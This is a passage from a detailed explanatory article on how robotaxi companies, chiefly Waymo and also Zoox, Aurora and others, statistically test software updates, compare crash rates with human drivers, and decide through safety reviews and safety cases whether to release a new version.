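| Event | Miles between events, old version | Miles per version to detect a 20% fall | Miles per version to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking or similar (invented rate) | 100,000 | 35 million (9 weeks) | 4.7 million (just over a week) |
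| Crash with a reported injury | 1.5 million | 530 million (2.6 years) | 70 million (18 weeks) |
| Crash that injures a pedestrian | 39 million | 14 billion (67 years) | 1.8 billion (9 years) |

With four weeks per release, each version would drive about 16 million miles. For an event that happens about once every 100,000 miles, that is enough to detect a fall of about 29% in its rate or a rise of about 34%. Smaller fleets need much longer. Tesla's mileage announcements can be read in two ways, and on the higher reading its driverless cars cover 100,000 miles a day. At that mileage, Tesla would need about seven weeks per version to detect a halving of the same event's rate and almost a year to detect a 20% fall.

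In the last row, which matters most for the stadium, even a doubling of pedestrian injuries would take more than four years per version to detect reliably. Engineers therefore can't use crash counts to judge whether the crowd update worked. They have to use more frequent events, such as close encounters. On the invented scorecard, the number of turns with a post-encroachment time (PET) under one second rose from 12 to 18 per 1,000. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would split 30 such events at least that unevenly about 36% of the time. With 6,500 turns per version, engineers would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

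That calculation treats each turn as independent, but turns on the same evening share the weather, the crowd and sometimes the police officer directing traffic. If the 1,000 turns come from ten evenings with 100 turns each, and the correlation between turns on the same evening is only 0.02, the variance of the estimate rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about 3. The 1,000 turns carry about as much information as 335 independent ones. Engineers would learn more by spreading the same number of turns over 100 evenings.

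A more dangerous mistake is to treat "no significant difference" as evidence that nothing got worse. A small test will rarely find a significant difference, even if the new version is much worse. Kalra and Paddock mention the proper alternative, a non-inferiority test, in which the company first decides how much deterioration it could accept and then tries to rule out anything larger. For an event that happens every 100,000 miles, ruling out a 20% deterioration takes about 31 million miles per version if the two versions are equally good, nearly as much driving as it takes to detect a 20% improvement. Showing that a change did no harm therefore takes a lot of driving, and engineers would have to show it for every behaviour that the retraining might have affected.

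### Running both versions on the same scenes

In simulation, engineers can test both versions on exactly the same crossings, which makes the comparison much more efficient. In an invented example, the old version fails 60 of the same 10,000 crossings and the new one fails 45. If each version had faced a different 10,000 crossings, a gap of 15 would be unconvincing, because chance alone would produce one at least that large about 14% of the time.

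When both versions run the same scenes, engineers can compare the results scene by scene. Both versions fail 35 scenes. The new version passes 25 that the old one failed, and fails 10 that the old one passed. The shared failures and the thousands of shared passes don't show which version is better, so the test uses only the 35 scenes where the results differ. If the versions were equally good, each of those scenes would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur only 1.7% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test (p ≈ 0.017).

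Testing both versions on the same scenes reduces the number of scenes needed, because it removes differences in difficulty between scenes. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of this size, a test would need about 37,000 scenes per version if each version ran on different scenes, but only about 12,000 if both ran on the same ones. The reduction is largest when the two versions fail mostly the same scenes, as they will after a small change.

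Simulation results also vary between identical runs, as Waymo found when it repeated its evaluation with unchanged software. Engineers can measure this variation by running the old version twice. If six scenes change from pass to fail between those runs and six change the other way, several of the 10 new failures may also be due to chance. Repeating each of the 35 scenes twenty times would show which changes are real.

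But a low p-value doesn't make the 10 new failures acceptable. McNemar's test counts every scene equally, whether the car scrapes a bumper or runs over a child, and however often the scene occurs on the road. Suppose each of the 25 fixed scenes comes up once in ten million miles and each of the 10 broken ones once in a million. The new version then avoids 2.5 failures per million miles but adds 10, so it fails more often on the road despite the low p-value.

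Like the close encounters on the invented scorecard, the 10 scenes may share a cause, such as a regression that affects anyone pushing a wheelchair, so someone has to watch all 10. Reviewing them takes an afternoon, whereas finding the same fault on the road could take years of driving, and someone could be injured first.

Testing many groups of scenes separately makes false alarms more likely. Waymo's collision avoidance tests use 35 groups. If a company checked that many and accepted a 5% false alarm rate in each, it would have an 83% chance of at least one false alarm even if the new version were no different from the old one. It can demand stronger evidence in each group, but will then miss more real regressions. A better approach is to respond to each alarm by running more scenes of that kind, since extra scenes are easy to simulate.

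### Making rare events common

The paired test compares two versions on a chosen set of scenes, so it doesn't measure how often either version would hit someone in ordinary traffic. Engineers could estimate that rate by simulating ordinary traffic, but if one in a million drives through a crowd ends in a collision, they would need about 100 million simulated drives to see 100 collisions and estimate the rate to within roughly 10%.

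Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed by making dangerous pedestrian behaviour more common in the simulation and then correcting for it. Each run gets a weight *w* = *f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the real probability of the pedestrians' behaviour *x* and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the simulation. The estimated collision rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a collision, divided by the total number of runs.

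Suppose collisions happen only when somebody suddenly steps out, which occurs in one passage in 10,000, and the car then fails to stop once in 100 times. Engineers make somebody step out in half the simulated passages, and correct for this by giving each of those runs a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, somebody steps out about 10,000 times and the car hits them about 100 times. The estimated collision rate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million passages. If people stepped out at the real rate in the simulation, engineers would need about 5,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

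If engineers have made the wrong behaviour more common, the method fails without any visible sign. For example, the candidate might also not recognise people carrying large umbrellas, causing one more collision per million passages. Only 10,000 of the simulated passages are ordinary ones, so they would produce an average of 0.01 umbrella collisions, and engineers would almost certainly see none. They would then report half the true collision rate, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. The danger is greatest after retraining, because engineers choose which behaviour to make more common by looking at how earlier versions failed.

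Crowds also make the weights unstable, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights for all the people in it. If altering one person's behaviour raises the average squared weight from 1 to 1.1, altering the behaviour of 50 people independently raises it to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. 100,000 runs would then give only about as much information as 850 ordinary ones. Altering only a few people's behaviour, and only at moments that matter, helps keep the weights stable.

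In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, Feng and colleagues sped up vehicle testing by using reinforcement learning to train the surrounding traffic to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They discarded uneventful moments from the training data so that the network could learn from the rare informative ones, and weighted the results so that they could still estimate the crash rate in normal traffic. The method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. They also tried it with a real car on test tracks, where the car had to respond to simulated vehicles. The simulated traffic didn't include stadium crowds, which are harder because so many people move at once.

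Later studies have used simulated traffic to test complete or nearly complete driving software. *TeraSim* (2025) estimates that the planner in Autoware, the open-source driving system, crashes once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The researchers gave the planner the true positions of all objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so their estimate leaves out crashes that start with a perception error, such as a missed pedestrian. Liu and colleagues' estimate for Autoware was about 1,000 times the human rate. The difference may come from the software version or from the simulated traffic, but either way a roughly twofold gap suggests how far such estimates can be trusted.

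The *TeraSim* test took about 6,000 simulated episodes and 936 hours on several large servers. A planner with a human driver's crash rate would need about 2,200 times as much simulated driving to produce as many crashes, which would take nearly 240 years on the same servers without further acceleration. Importance sampling is therefore most valuable for testing good driving software. An accurate simulator is also most valuable there, because engineers understand the remaining crashes least.

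### Whether the old version's record counts

If the old version drove 50 million miles safely and engineers changed only how the car behaves in crowds, those miles are probably some evidence that the new version is safe, so it seems wasteful to start from zero. Bayesian inference lets analysts include this evidence. They assign a probability to each possible crash rate before the test (the prior) and update it with the results. But nobody can honestly assign a probability to every possible crash rate, and for rare events the answer depends heavily on the prior.

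Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and others have developed a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference. Analysts state only one or two beliefs that they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the crash rate is below a low level ε. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit these beliefs. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

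Suppose the rate has to be below *p*, which is higher than ε, and analysts have confidence θ that it is below ε. After *n* miles without an event, the worst prior is one that puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *p*, where a failing car is hardest to tell from a passing one. The confidence that the car meets the requirement is then at least

θe^(−εn)/(θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

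If *p* is the human death rate, ε is a tenth of it, and the prior confidence θ is 90%, analysts reach 95% confidence after 76 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. If θ is 50%, they need 300 million miles, which is more than the rule of three requires. A death within the 76 million miles would reduce the guaranteed confidence to 66% or less.

Confidence in a new release depends crucially on believing that the change did no harm. Suppose the old version's record gives analysts 95% confidence that its event rate is below one per million miles, and they are 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The probability that the new version meets the same limit is then at least 95% + 90% − 100% = 85%. If the company only requires a rate below one per 100,000 miles, the new version must drive about 134,000 miles without an event for analysts to be 95% confident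 that it meets this looser limit. Without the old record, it would need 300,000 miles.

Confidence carried over from earlier versions falls quickly without new evidence. If the company is 90% sure about each change, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to 45% after five releases and to zero after ten. If it is 99% sure each time, the guaranteed confidence is still 85% after ten.

Analysts who use the old version's probabilities as the prior for a new version can be overconfident in it, even if they are certain that it is no worse. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao showed this in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (2020). Suppose the old version has a 90% chance of a good rate, 0.1 events per million miles, and a 10% chance of a terrible one, 10 per million. The update leaves a good rate unchanged but lowers a terrible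 one to 2 per million, which is still above a limit of 1 per million. After 200,000 miles without an event, the old prior gives 98.5% confidence that the new version is within the limit. The correct figure is 92.9%, because a system with 2 events per million miles is more likely than one with 10 to drive that far without an event.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini use similar reasoning to justify a gradual start. Suppose analysts are 90% sure that a version is so safe that they can ignore its risk, and know nothing about its event rate if it isn't. If it has driven *n* miles without an event, the chance that it will drive another *n* without one is at least 97.4%, whatever the unknown rate. This bound covers only the next *n* miles, but a company deciding whether to double a version's mileage doesn't need a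 longer forecast.

The weak point here is the confidence that a change did no harm. Engineers who have just spent months on a release are badly placed to judge it. Waymo presumably believed that its new prediction software was an improvement before some of its cars drove past stopped school buses. The company's past releases are a better guide, but even 50 releases without a serious regression would only show, by the rule of three, that the risk per release is below about 6%. Miles driven on earlier versions are also most useful for judging behaviour that hasn't changed, and least useful for judging how the cars drive through crowds, which is what the engineers altered.

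### Waymo's crash record against human drivers

Waymo has driven far more miles without a human driver than any other American company. The most recent peer-reviewed crash-rate study that the company cites is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles, up to the end of January 2025. The largest reduction was at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles than human drivers would have had (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Crashes there in which an airbag deployed were 91% lower (76% to 98%). The reduction in pedestrian crashes was also statistically significant.

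Waymo applies the same methods to newer data on its website. By June 2026, its cars had been in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had been in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have been in 93. If the 93 is exact, a count of seven is consistent with a true reduction of 84% to 97%.

These totals pool every software version since driverless service began. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by version would reduce statistical power. Its figures imply about 156 injury crashes up to March 2026 and 183 up to June, or 27 in the second quarter, compared with the 34 expected if the rate had stayed constant. A difference of at least seven in either direction would occur by chance about 20% of the time. Three months of driving by the whole fleet therefore couldn't establish whether the newer software was any better.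 The comparison also ignores changes in the mix of cities and later corrections to the data.

For this reason, Waymo's approval process uses more than crash counts. Favarò and colleagues write that the company also compares each candidate version's predicted collision rate, which includes simulated events, with the rates for earlier releases, and tries to trace any change to specific engineering work.

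The choice of human baseline affects the result more than chance does. Waymo uses police-reported crashes in the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%.

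In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and excluded 78% as too minor. Of the rest, 64 happened in Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.40. The institute's headline figure of 68% fewer crashes comes from this result.

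Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian. The ratio is 0.24, but its interval runs from 0.03 to 1.69, so the study can't show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers around pedestrians. The ratio for cyclists is 1.19, based on three crashes, and its interval of 0.38 to 3.69 is also inconclusive.

Waymo's human baseline for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from location, because the IIHS team used the whole urbanised area, including quieter places, while Waymo's cars drive mainly where demand for taxis is high. Waymo's weighting by location makes sense, since a downtown robotaxi should be compared with downtown drivers, but whether the reduction in crashes looks modest or dramatic then depends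 partly on a statistical adjustment. For pedestrian crashes, Waymo's baseline is about four times the IIHS one, so its seven injuries are 93% below its own baseline but would be about 69% below the IIHS one.

Counting crashes instead of vehicles can also distort the comparison. When two human drivers collide, national statistics record one crash but two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the crashed-vehicle rate. Using the crash rate would make robotaxis look about 1.7 times as dangerous as they are.

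Empty cars also complicate injury figures, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In the IIHS data, 81% of the crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with someone in the car. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes are also down by 82%. That is a good answer for crashes between vehicles. The problem doesn't arise for pedestrians, who are just as vulnerable to an empty car.

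Insurance claims don't depend on what drivers report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. But both baselines include drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that having fewer crashes than people doesn't alone make a fleet safe.

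Most other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than crashes overall, its share falls. In Waymo's figures, crashes that injure pedestrians make up 4% of its own injury crashes and would make up 9% of human drivers'. An engineer could compare two software versions the same way, but if the pedestrian share doubles after an update, the car may have become worse around pedestrians, or it may be getting into fewer crashes of other kinds.

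These studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Their methods have different weaknesses but produce the same result. However, a fleet can have a low average crash rate over ten months even if its newest software version is dangerous in some places, such as outside stadiums.

### Fifty releases a year

Statistical tests assess each release separately, but a company's chance of releasing a serious regression grows with the number of releases. Suppose that, after testing, each release has a 2% chance of carrying a serious regression onto the road. With 50 independent releases a year, the chance of at least one serious regression that year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. With a release every four weeks, or 13 a year, the chance would be 23%.

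To keep the annual risk below 5% with 50 releases a year, the company would need to reduce the risk per release to about 0.1%. It could not demonstrate this from its own record, because by the rule of three it would need about 3,000 consecutive releases without a serious regression, or 60 years' worth.

The releases are unlikely to be independent, because the same engineers test them with the same simulator. If simulated pedestrians give way to cars too often, every version that relies on pedestrians giving way will pass, so failures will come in clusters. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that all of a year's 50 releases are bad and a 98% chance that all are fine. The average is still one bad release a year, but most years have none, and a company could easily mistake a run of good years for proof that its tests work.

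Releasing less often lets each version drive more miles before the next one replaces it, so engineers have a better chance of noticing a problem. But it also keeps known faults on the road for longer. If the risk comes from each change to the software, putting four changes into one release leaves the total risk about the same and makes it harder to find which change caused a problem.

Small regressions can accumulate without any single release failing its tests. If the company can't measure differences smaller than 2%, it may accept candidates that are each up to 2% worse than their predecessor, and 50 such releases could make the car 2.7 times as dangerous (1.02⁵⁰). Engineers can guard against this by also testing each candidate on the same scenes as a fixed version from a year or more ago. A slow decline at the stadium crossing, for example, would be much easier to see in a comparison with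 last season's software than with last month's.

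## The decision to release

After testing, the company has simulation scores, counts from supervised drives and a list of open bugs, and many of the numbers have wide margins of error. People weigh these results and take responsibility for the decision to release. A formula alone can't make that decision, because someone would first have to choose how to weigh different harms against each other, such as minutes of blocked traffic against a frightened pedestrian.

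Favarò and colleagues have given probably the fullest public account of how a robotaxi company makes release decisions. They describe the review that Waymo carries out before it releases safety-relevant software, moves into a new area or introduces a new vehicle. The reviewers decide whether the residual risk (the risk that remains after engineers have dealt with all known hazards) is "unreasonable". The term comes from ISO 26262, an international standard on malfunctions in road vehicles, which defines a risk as unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable (quoted in Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). Software can't be tested directly against that definition, so Waymo has broken the question down into twelve criteria.

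### Waymo's twelve criteria

Three of the criteria concern the engineering process. For system safety, analysts list what could go wrong, including failed parts, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse. They rate each cause by its probability and the worst harm it could plausibly do, and engineers have to reduce any risk above a set target. For verification and validation, engineers write requirements and attach a test to each, and if a requirement has no passing test, they assess how dangerous that is. For cybersecurity, they compare how feasible an attack is with how much harm it could cause. Reviewers can check whether the planned work is complete, which guards against carelessness, but this check can miss a hazard that the team never listed, such as crowds.

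Two criteria concern collisions. Collision avoidance testing compares the candidate with a reference driver model such as NIEON, and each group of scenes has its own minimum score. For predicted collision risk, analysts estimate how many collisions of each severity the candidate would have per million miles. They compare this estimate with the rate for real human drivers, adjusted for similar driving, and with earlier releases. A candidate could therefore have a much lower predicted risk than human drivers and still raise questions because it is worse than the version it would replace.

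To assess compliance with road rules, Waymo translates traffic laws into testable requirements, sets minimum scores, and compares predicted violation rates with targets for the rules it prioritizes. Staff also review a sample of the violations. The impeded progress criterion covers cars that stop, slow down or get stranded where they shouldn't. Analysts compare the predicted rates with targets, taking into account how long cars delay other traffic and whether they stop near fast roads, where another vehicle may hit them. These two criteria conflict at the stadium. A car that waits for every pedestrian obeys the crosswalk rules but blocks the street. Engineers can reduce the blocking by making the car wait less, but it may then break those rules.

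The criterion for vulnerable road users relies more on judgement than on a score. Analysts gather notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists and others found while assessing all the criteria, look for clusters, and judge whether overall performance meets targets suited to the place. The high-severity criterion covers situations where someone could be badly hurt, however rare they are. Waymo checks that its tests cover the foreseeable situations and that the candidate handles them well, including situations the car itself starts. Setting off too soon behind a slow walker would fall under this criterion.

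The last three criteria deal with open problems. Waymo sorts bugs by the worst harm they could plausibly cause, even if they have caused none so far, and must decide how to handle each one within the scope of the release. Under the risk management criterion, any risk that remains above "very low" after engineers have reduced it becomes an "escalated issue", with a deadline and its own approval. A release can therefore go ahead with known problems if somebody has accepted each of them. For the field safety criterion, reviewers assess how well the monitoring of cars on the road works, including the staff who do it and can suspend the service.

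### Three tiers of approval

Each criterion has an owner, who runs the tests or analyses for it and writes a report on every candidate. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides and is responsible for the result.

The same people set the targets before each evaluation begins. Owners propose them, the committee turns them into formal guidance, and the Board approves them. Setting the targets in advance makes it harder for managers to decide after a disappointing result that the target was too strict.

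Reviewers also receive what Waymo calls a "hillclimbing report", which contains measures that engineers can calculate often and compare between releases to confirm that an update has changed performance as intended. For the crowd update, average time blocked would be an obvious choice. These measures inform the decision but aren't among the formal criteria. Favarò and colleagues add that "hillclimbing" doesn't mean formally optimising the software for a measure, which is sensible because software optimised to reduce time blocked would learn to push through crowds. New safety criteria also start out as background information, and some later "graduate" to the formal list.

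The Board can approve a release with limits. It can exclude new conditions such as denser fog, slow the rollout, cap the fleet's total mileage, or allow more miles in some cities than in others. A mileage cap limits expected harm, which is the rate of harm multiplied by the distance driven. If analysts can only rule out rates above two injury crashes per million miles, a cap of 250,000 miles keeps the expected number of such crashes to at most 0.5.

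Favarò and colleagues don't give numerical targets, and in one place they print the letter X where a percentage would go. They think industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure, then on minimum values. The missing numbers matter because opinions differ enormously on how safe is safe enough, and a company could apply all twelve criteria faithfully with any of several targets in mind. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites Kalra and Groves (2017), who argued for allowing cars that are 10% safer than human drivers. It also cites Peng Liu and colleagues (2018), who found that people might tolerate a car four or five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept only one that was 100 times as safe. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions two other options, comparing the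 car only with unimpaired drivers or aiming for no crashes at all in which the car is at fault.

No criterion formally outranks another, and a single failed measure seldom determines the decision, according to Favarò and colleagues. They report that single events have nevertheless blocked a deployment and led Waymo to restrict one already under way, but they don't say what those events were.

Waymo's recall over school buses is an example of some of this governance. The Field Safety Committee that ordered the hotfix also began analysing the behaviour's relative risk. The Safety Board took up the problem on 2 December 2025, nearly five weeks after the committee's decision. It considered how often human drivers pass school buses improperly and decided on a recall, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA.

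### The crowd update before the Safety Board

Suppose the new version on the invented scorecard comes up for review. Its hillclimbing report looks excellent because the cars block traffic for less time and need less remote help. The owner of the impeded progress criterion is pleased with the results. Collision avoidance testing finds no problems, because it covers only conflicts that somebody else starts.

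The predicted collision rate hardly changes either. Per 1,000 turns, the new version has six more encounters with a post-encroachment time (PET) under one second. If the fleet makes 5,000 such turns a week, and one such encounter in 10,000 injures somebody, the update adds 0.003 injuries a week. A fleet with Waymo's mileage and crash rate has about 2.6 injury crashes a week from all causes, so this is an increase of roughly a tenth of 1%. A slight improvement in changing lanes would outweigh that increase and hide it in the overall rate.

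Only the criterion for vulnerable road users reveals the problem. The person responsible for that criterion has watched the recordings and reports that half of the close encounters involved children or people with walking sticks. Engineers file a bug, which becomes an escalated issue because the worst plausible outcome is that the car knocks down someone who can't get out of the way.

It would be better for the Board to send the candidate back and have engineers retrain it with more slow walkers, even though the old version would go on blocking the street for another month. Approving the release but keeping the cars away from the stadium on match days would address crowd density, but the problem is slow walkers, who use every crosswalk in the city. A mileage cap would expose fewer people to the fault, but those exposed would be no safer. If the release also contained an urgent fix for another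 fault, the company could add that fix to the old version and send it out as a hotfix.

### Keeping the safety case valid

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo organises its safety case around the twelve criteria. For each one, it argues that the criterion is reasonable and that the company's methods provide credible evidence that the cars meet it. Any change to the software can undermine the argument. According to *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014), developers have traditionally checked by hand whether the evidence still supports each claim, whether the argument covers any new requirements, and whether its logic still holds.

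Vöst and Wagner (2016) argued in *Keeping Continuous Deliveries Safe* that developers have to update the safety analysis with every change as well as rerun the old tests, because the tests are based on that analysis. The old robotaxi software stopped at the edge of the crowd, so its developers had little reason to test what happens if people surround a moving car and a child crouches in front of the bumper to pick up a scarf. The new software drives in among people, and it could pass every old test without being tested in that situation.

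The table below shows how engineers might trace the effects of the crowd update through an invented safety case.

| Claim | Effect of the crowd update | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| The car can stop if its main computer fails | Probably none | Confirmation that the backup system and its timing are unchanged |
| The car stops for someone who breaks out of a group | Its predictions and its speed in crowds have changed | Collision avoidance tests and staged crossings |
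| The car waits until slow walkers are clear | The update changes this behaviour directly | New scenes, track tests and supervised turns |
| The car stays stopped for a school bus | It relies on the same prediction network | School bus scenes |
| Remote staff can free a stuck car | Calls are rarer, but the car may be deeper in the crowd | Exercises with remote staff |

After Waymo changed its prediction software, the software classified some cars that were waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and according to the recall report these had not caused the fault before. A review confined to claims about prediction would have missed the fault, because it appeared in a feature that nobody had changed.

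Researchers have tried to automate the search for affected claims. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) describes a method that follows recorded links between the parts of a system and the claims about them, and marks the claims that a change may affect. The aim is to reuse as much of the old case as is still sound. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) applies a similar idea to automated parking. When the requirements change, a program finds the branch of the argument affected, directly or indirectly, and updates only that branch.

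These methods depend on the links between changes and claims. In hand-written software, a change to the parking brake might affect five claims out of 200. If engineers retrain a network that controls all the driving, accurate links connect the change to nearly every claim about how the car drives, so the program saves little work. It remains useful for claims about hardware, doors, cleaning and staff.

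Nobody has settled how often developers should redo the whole safety case. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019) recommends analysing only what has changed, but leaves open whether a small change should require a new safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) estimates that a complete case may contain more than 150 smaller ones. If one person spent two hours reviewing each, the full review would take seven or eight weeks, which is longer than the gap between many releases.

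*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) advises developers to weigh the risk of releasing an update against the risk of keeping the current version, which may, for instance, have a critical flaw. The risk of keeping the current version is a strong argument for releasing a hotfix, but a weaker one for releasing the crowd update, where the old version's main fault is that it holds up traffic.

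### What the standards cover

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a camera that goes dark. ISO 21448 covers cars that work as designed but whose design or abilities aren't good enough. For example, the software may predict that a man with a walking stick will cross as fast as everyone else, because the specification was incomplete or the network is bad at prediction. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour and try to reduce the number of dangerous situations they don't yet know about.

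UL 4600 covers the safety of an autonomous vehicle as a whole and centres on the safety case. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding up the risks from separate hazards, whereas UL 4600 strongly recommends it. UL 4600 also counts damage to property, animals and the environment as losses. However, it leaves whoever writes the safety case to define what "safe" means, so two companies could both conform while accepting very different levels of risk.

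ISO/TS 5083 is specifically about designing and testing automated driving systems. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* bases its treatment of the period after release on this document because the document emphasizes monitoring. The framework also calls for analysing how each update affects safety.

Koopman and Widen think existing definitions of safety are too narrow for driverless cars. A robotaxi that stops because it can't handle a situation may avoid a crash but block a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. Waymo's impeded progress criterion covers part of this problem. Koopman and Widen also find it remarkable that American carmakers, unlike companies in other life-critical industries, have never had to follow their own industry's safety standards.

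### What other companies publish

Zoox (2026) relies mainly on adding up risks. Before each safety-relevant release, it estimates how many miles its robotaxis would drive per collision, per injury and per death. The estimate combines the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the company's operations, including mistakes by remote staff. The estimate must meet a target based on human crash data, adjusted for the speeds of the roads in Zoox's service area. The company describes the target as "significantly safer" than a human driver. Before final approval, human drivers monitor the new software on public roads in converted test cars, because the robotaxi has no steering wheel.

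At Waymo, by contrast, Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative total of risks from such diverse sources "is not currently achievable". Qi Hommes, a vice president at Zoox, told Axios that Zoox adds up all the risk and that she believes no one else does (*How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026). The accuracy of that total depends on every assumption that goes into it.

Hommes said that three million miles of real driving had given Zoox "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That confidence is plausible for injuries. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 11 injury crashes over that distance, which is enough to notice a large difference between them and Zoox's vehicles. But they would cause only about 0.03 deaths. By the rule of three, three million miles without a death would rule out only death rates more than 90 times the human rate, so Zoox's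 estimate for deaths rests almost entirely on its models.

The overall injury rate can also improve while one type of injury becomes more common. In an invented example, an update reduces injuries during lane changes from 0.30 to 0.20 per million miles, but raises injuries to pedestrians in crowds from 0.02 to 0.05. The average distance per injury rises from 3.1 million to 4 million miles, even though the injury rate in crowds more than doubles. Zoox partly guards against this with a separate set of rare emergencies, many involving vulnerable road users, in which the robotaxi has to do at least as well as an ordinary human driver. Zoox also tracks near misses and violations of road rules.

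Zoox published its framework three weeks after recalling all its robotaxis, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). An earlier recall report, filed with NHTSA, shows that the company also releases partial fixes. After finding 62 cases in which its cars crossed a lane line unnecessarily, Zoox released an update on 7 November 2025 that addressed some of them, and developed another in December. Releasing a partial fix is reasonable if it makes nothing else worse, since waiting for a complete one would have left the easier faults uncorrected for another month.

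Aurora publishes more about the structure of its safety argument than about its targets. Its safety case for driverless lorries divides the claim that they are acceptably safe into five parts: the system drives proficiently, fails safely, keeps improving, withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and is trustworthy. Aurora assigns each detailed claim to a team, which has to produce the evidence. Aurora's *Guiding the Industry* describes guidance from an industry consortium that concentrates on these lowest-level claims because they are specific enough to test. According to Amazon's *AUMOVIO and AWS Join Forces to Transform Autonomous Driving Development*, Aurora's system met over 10,000 requirements and passed 4.5 million tests during validation for driverless use. Readers can judge the amount of work from these totals, but not how hard the tests were.

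Motional, which is developing a robotaxi, has a safety review board and lets employees report concerns anonymously, according to its *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026*. It bases decisions about new driverless milestones on simulation, track tests, road tests and checks of safety-critical systems. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* uses Wayve's end-to-end driving system as a case study to show how developers could organise a safety case for such a system, but it doesn't show what Wayve requires before a release. Tesla hasn't disclosed its internal targets for FSD v15.

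### Companies that judge themselves

Each of these companies decides for itself whether its software is good enough to release. Koopman (2024) lists the lack of required independent technical oversight among the industry's ethical problems and urges companies to state their release criteria in advance. Waymo has published its criteria but not the thresholds. Because most people affected by these cars can't fully vet the industry's claims, the Center for Auto Safety's *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) offers regulators and the public questions to ask.

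The staff who wrote Waymo's safety case had not developed or run the methods it describes, and another internal reviewer checks their work for bias. This separation helps guard against honest mistakes, though they all still work for Waymo. Aurora went further and hired an outside firm, Edge Case, to audit its safety case in early 2026. According to Aurora, the auditors assessed the case's structure and claims against federal safety elements and industry standards. Such an audit can show that a company is making the right claims, but to check a particular release, auditors would also have to examine the new evidence for it.

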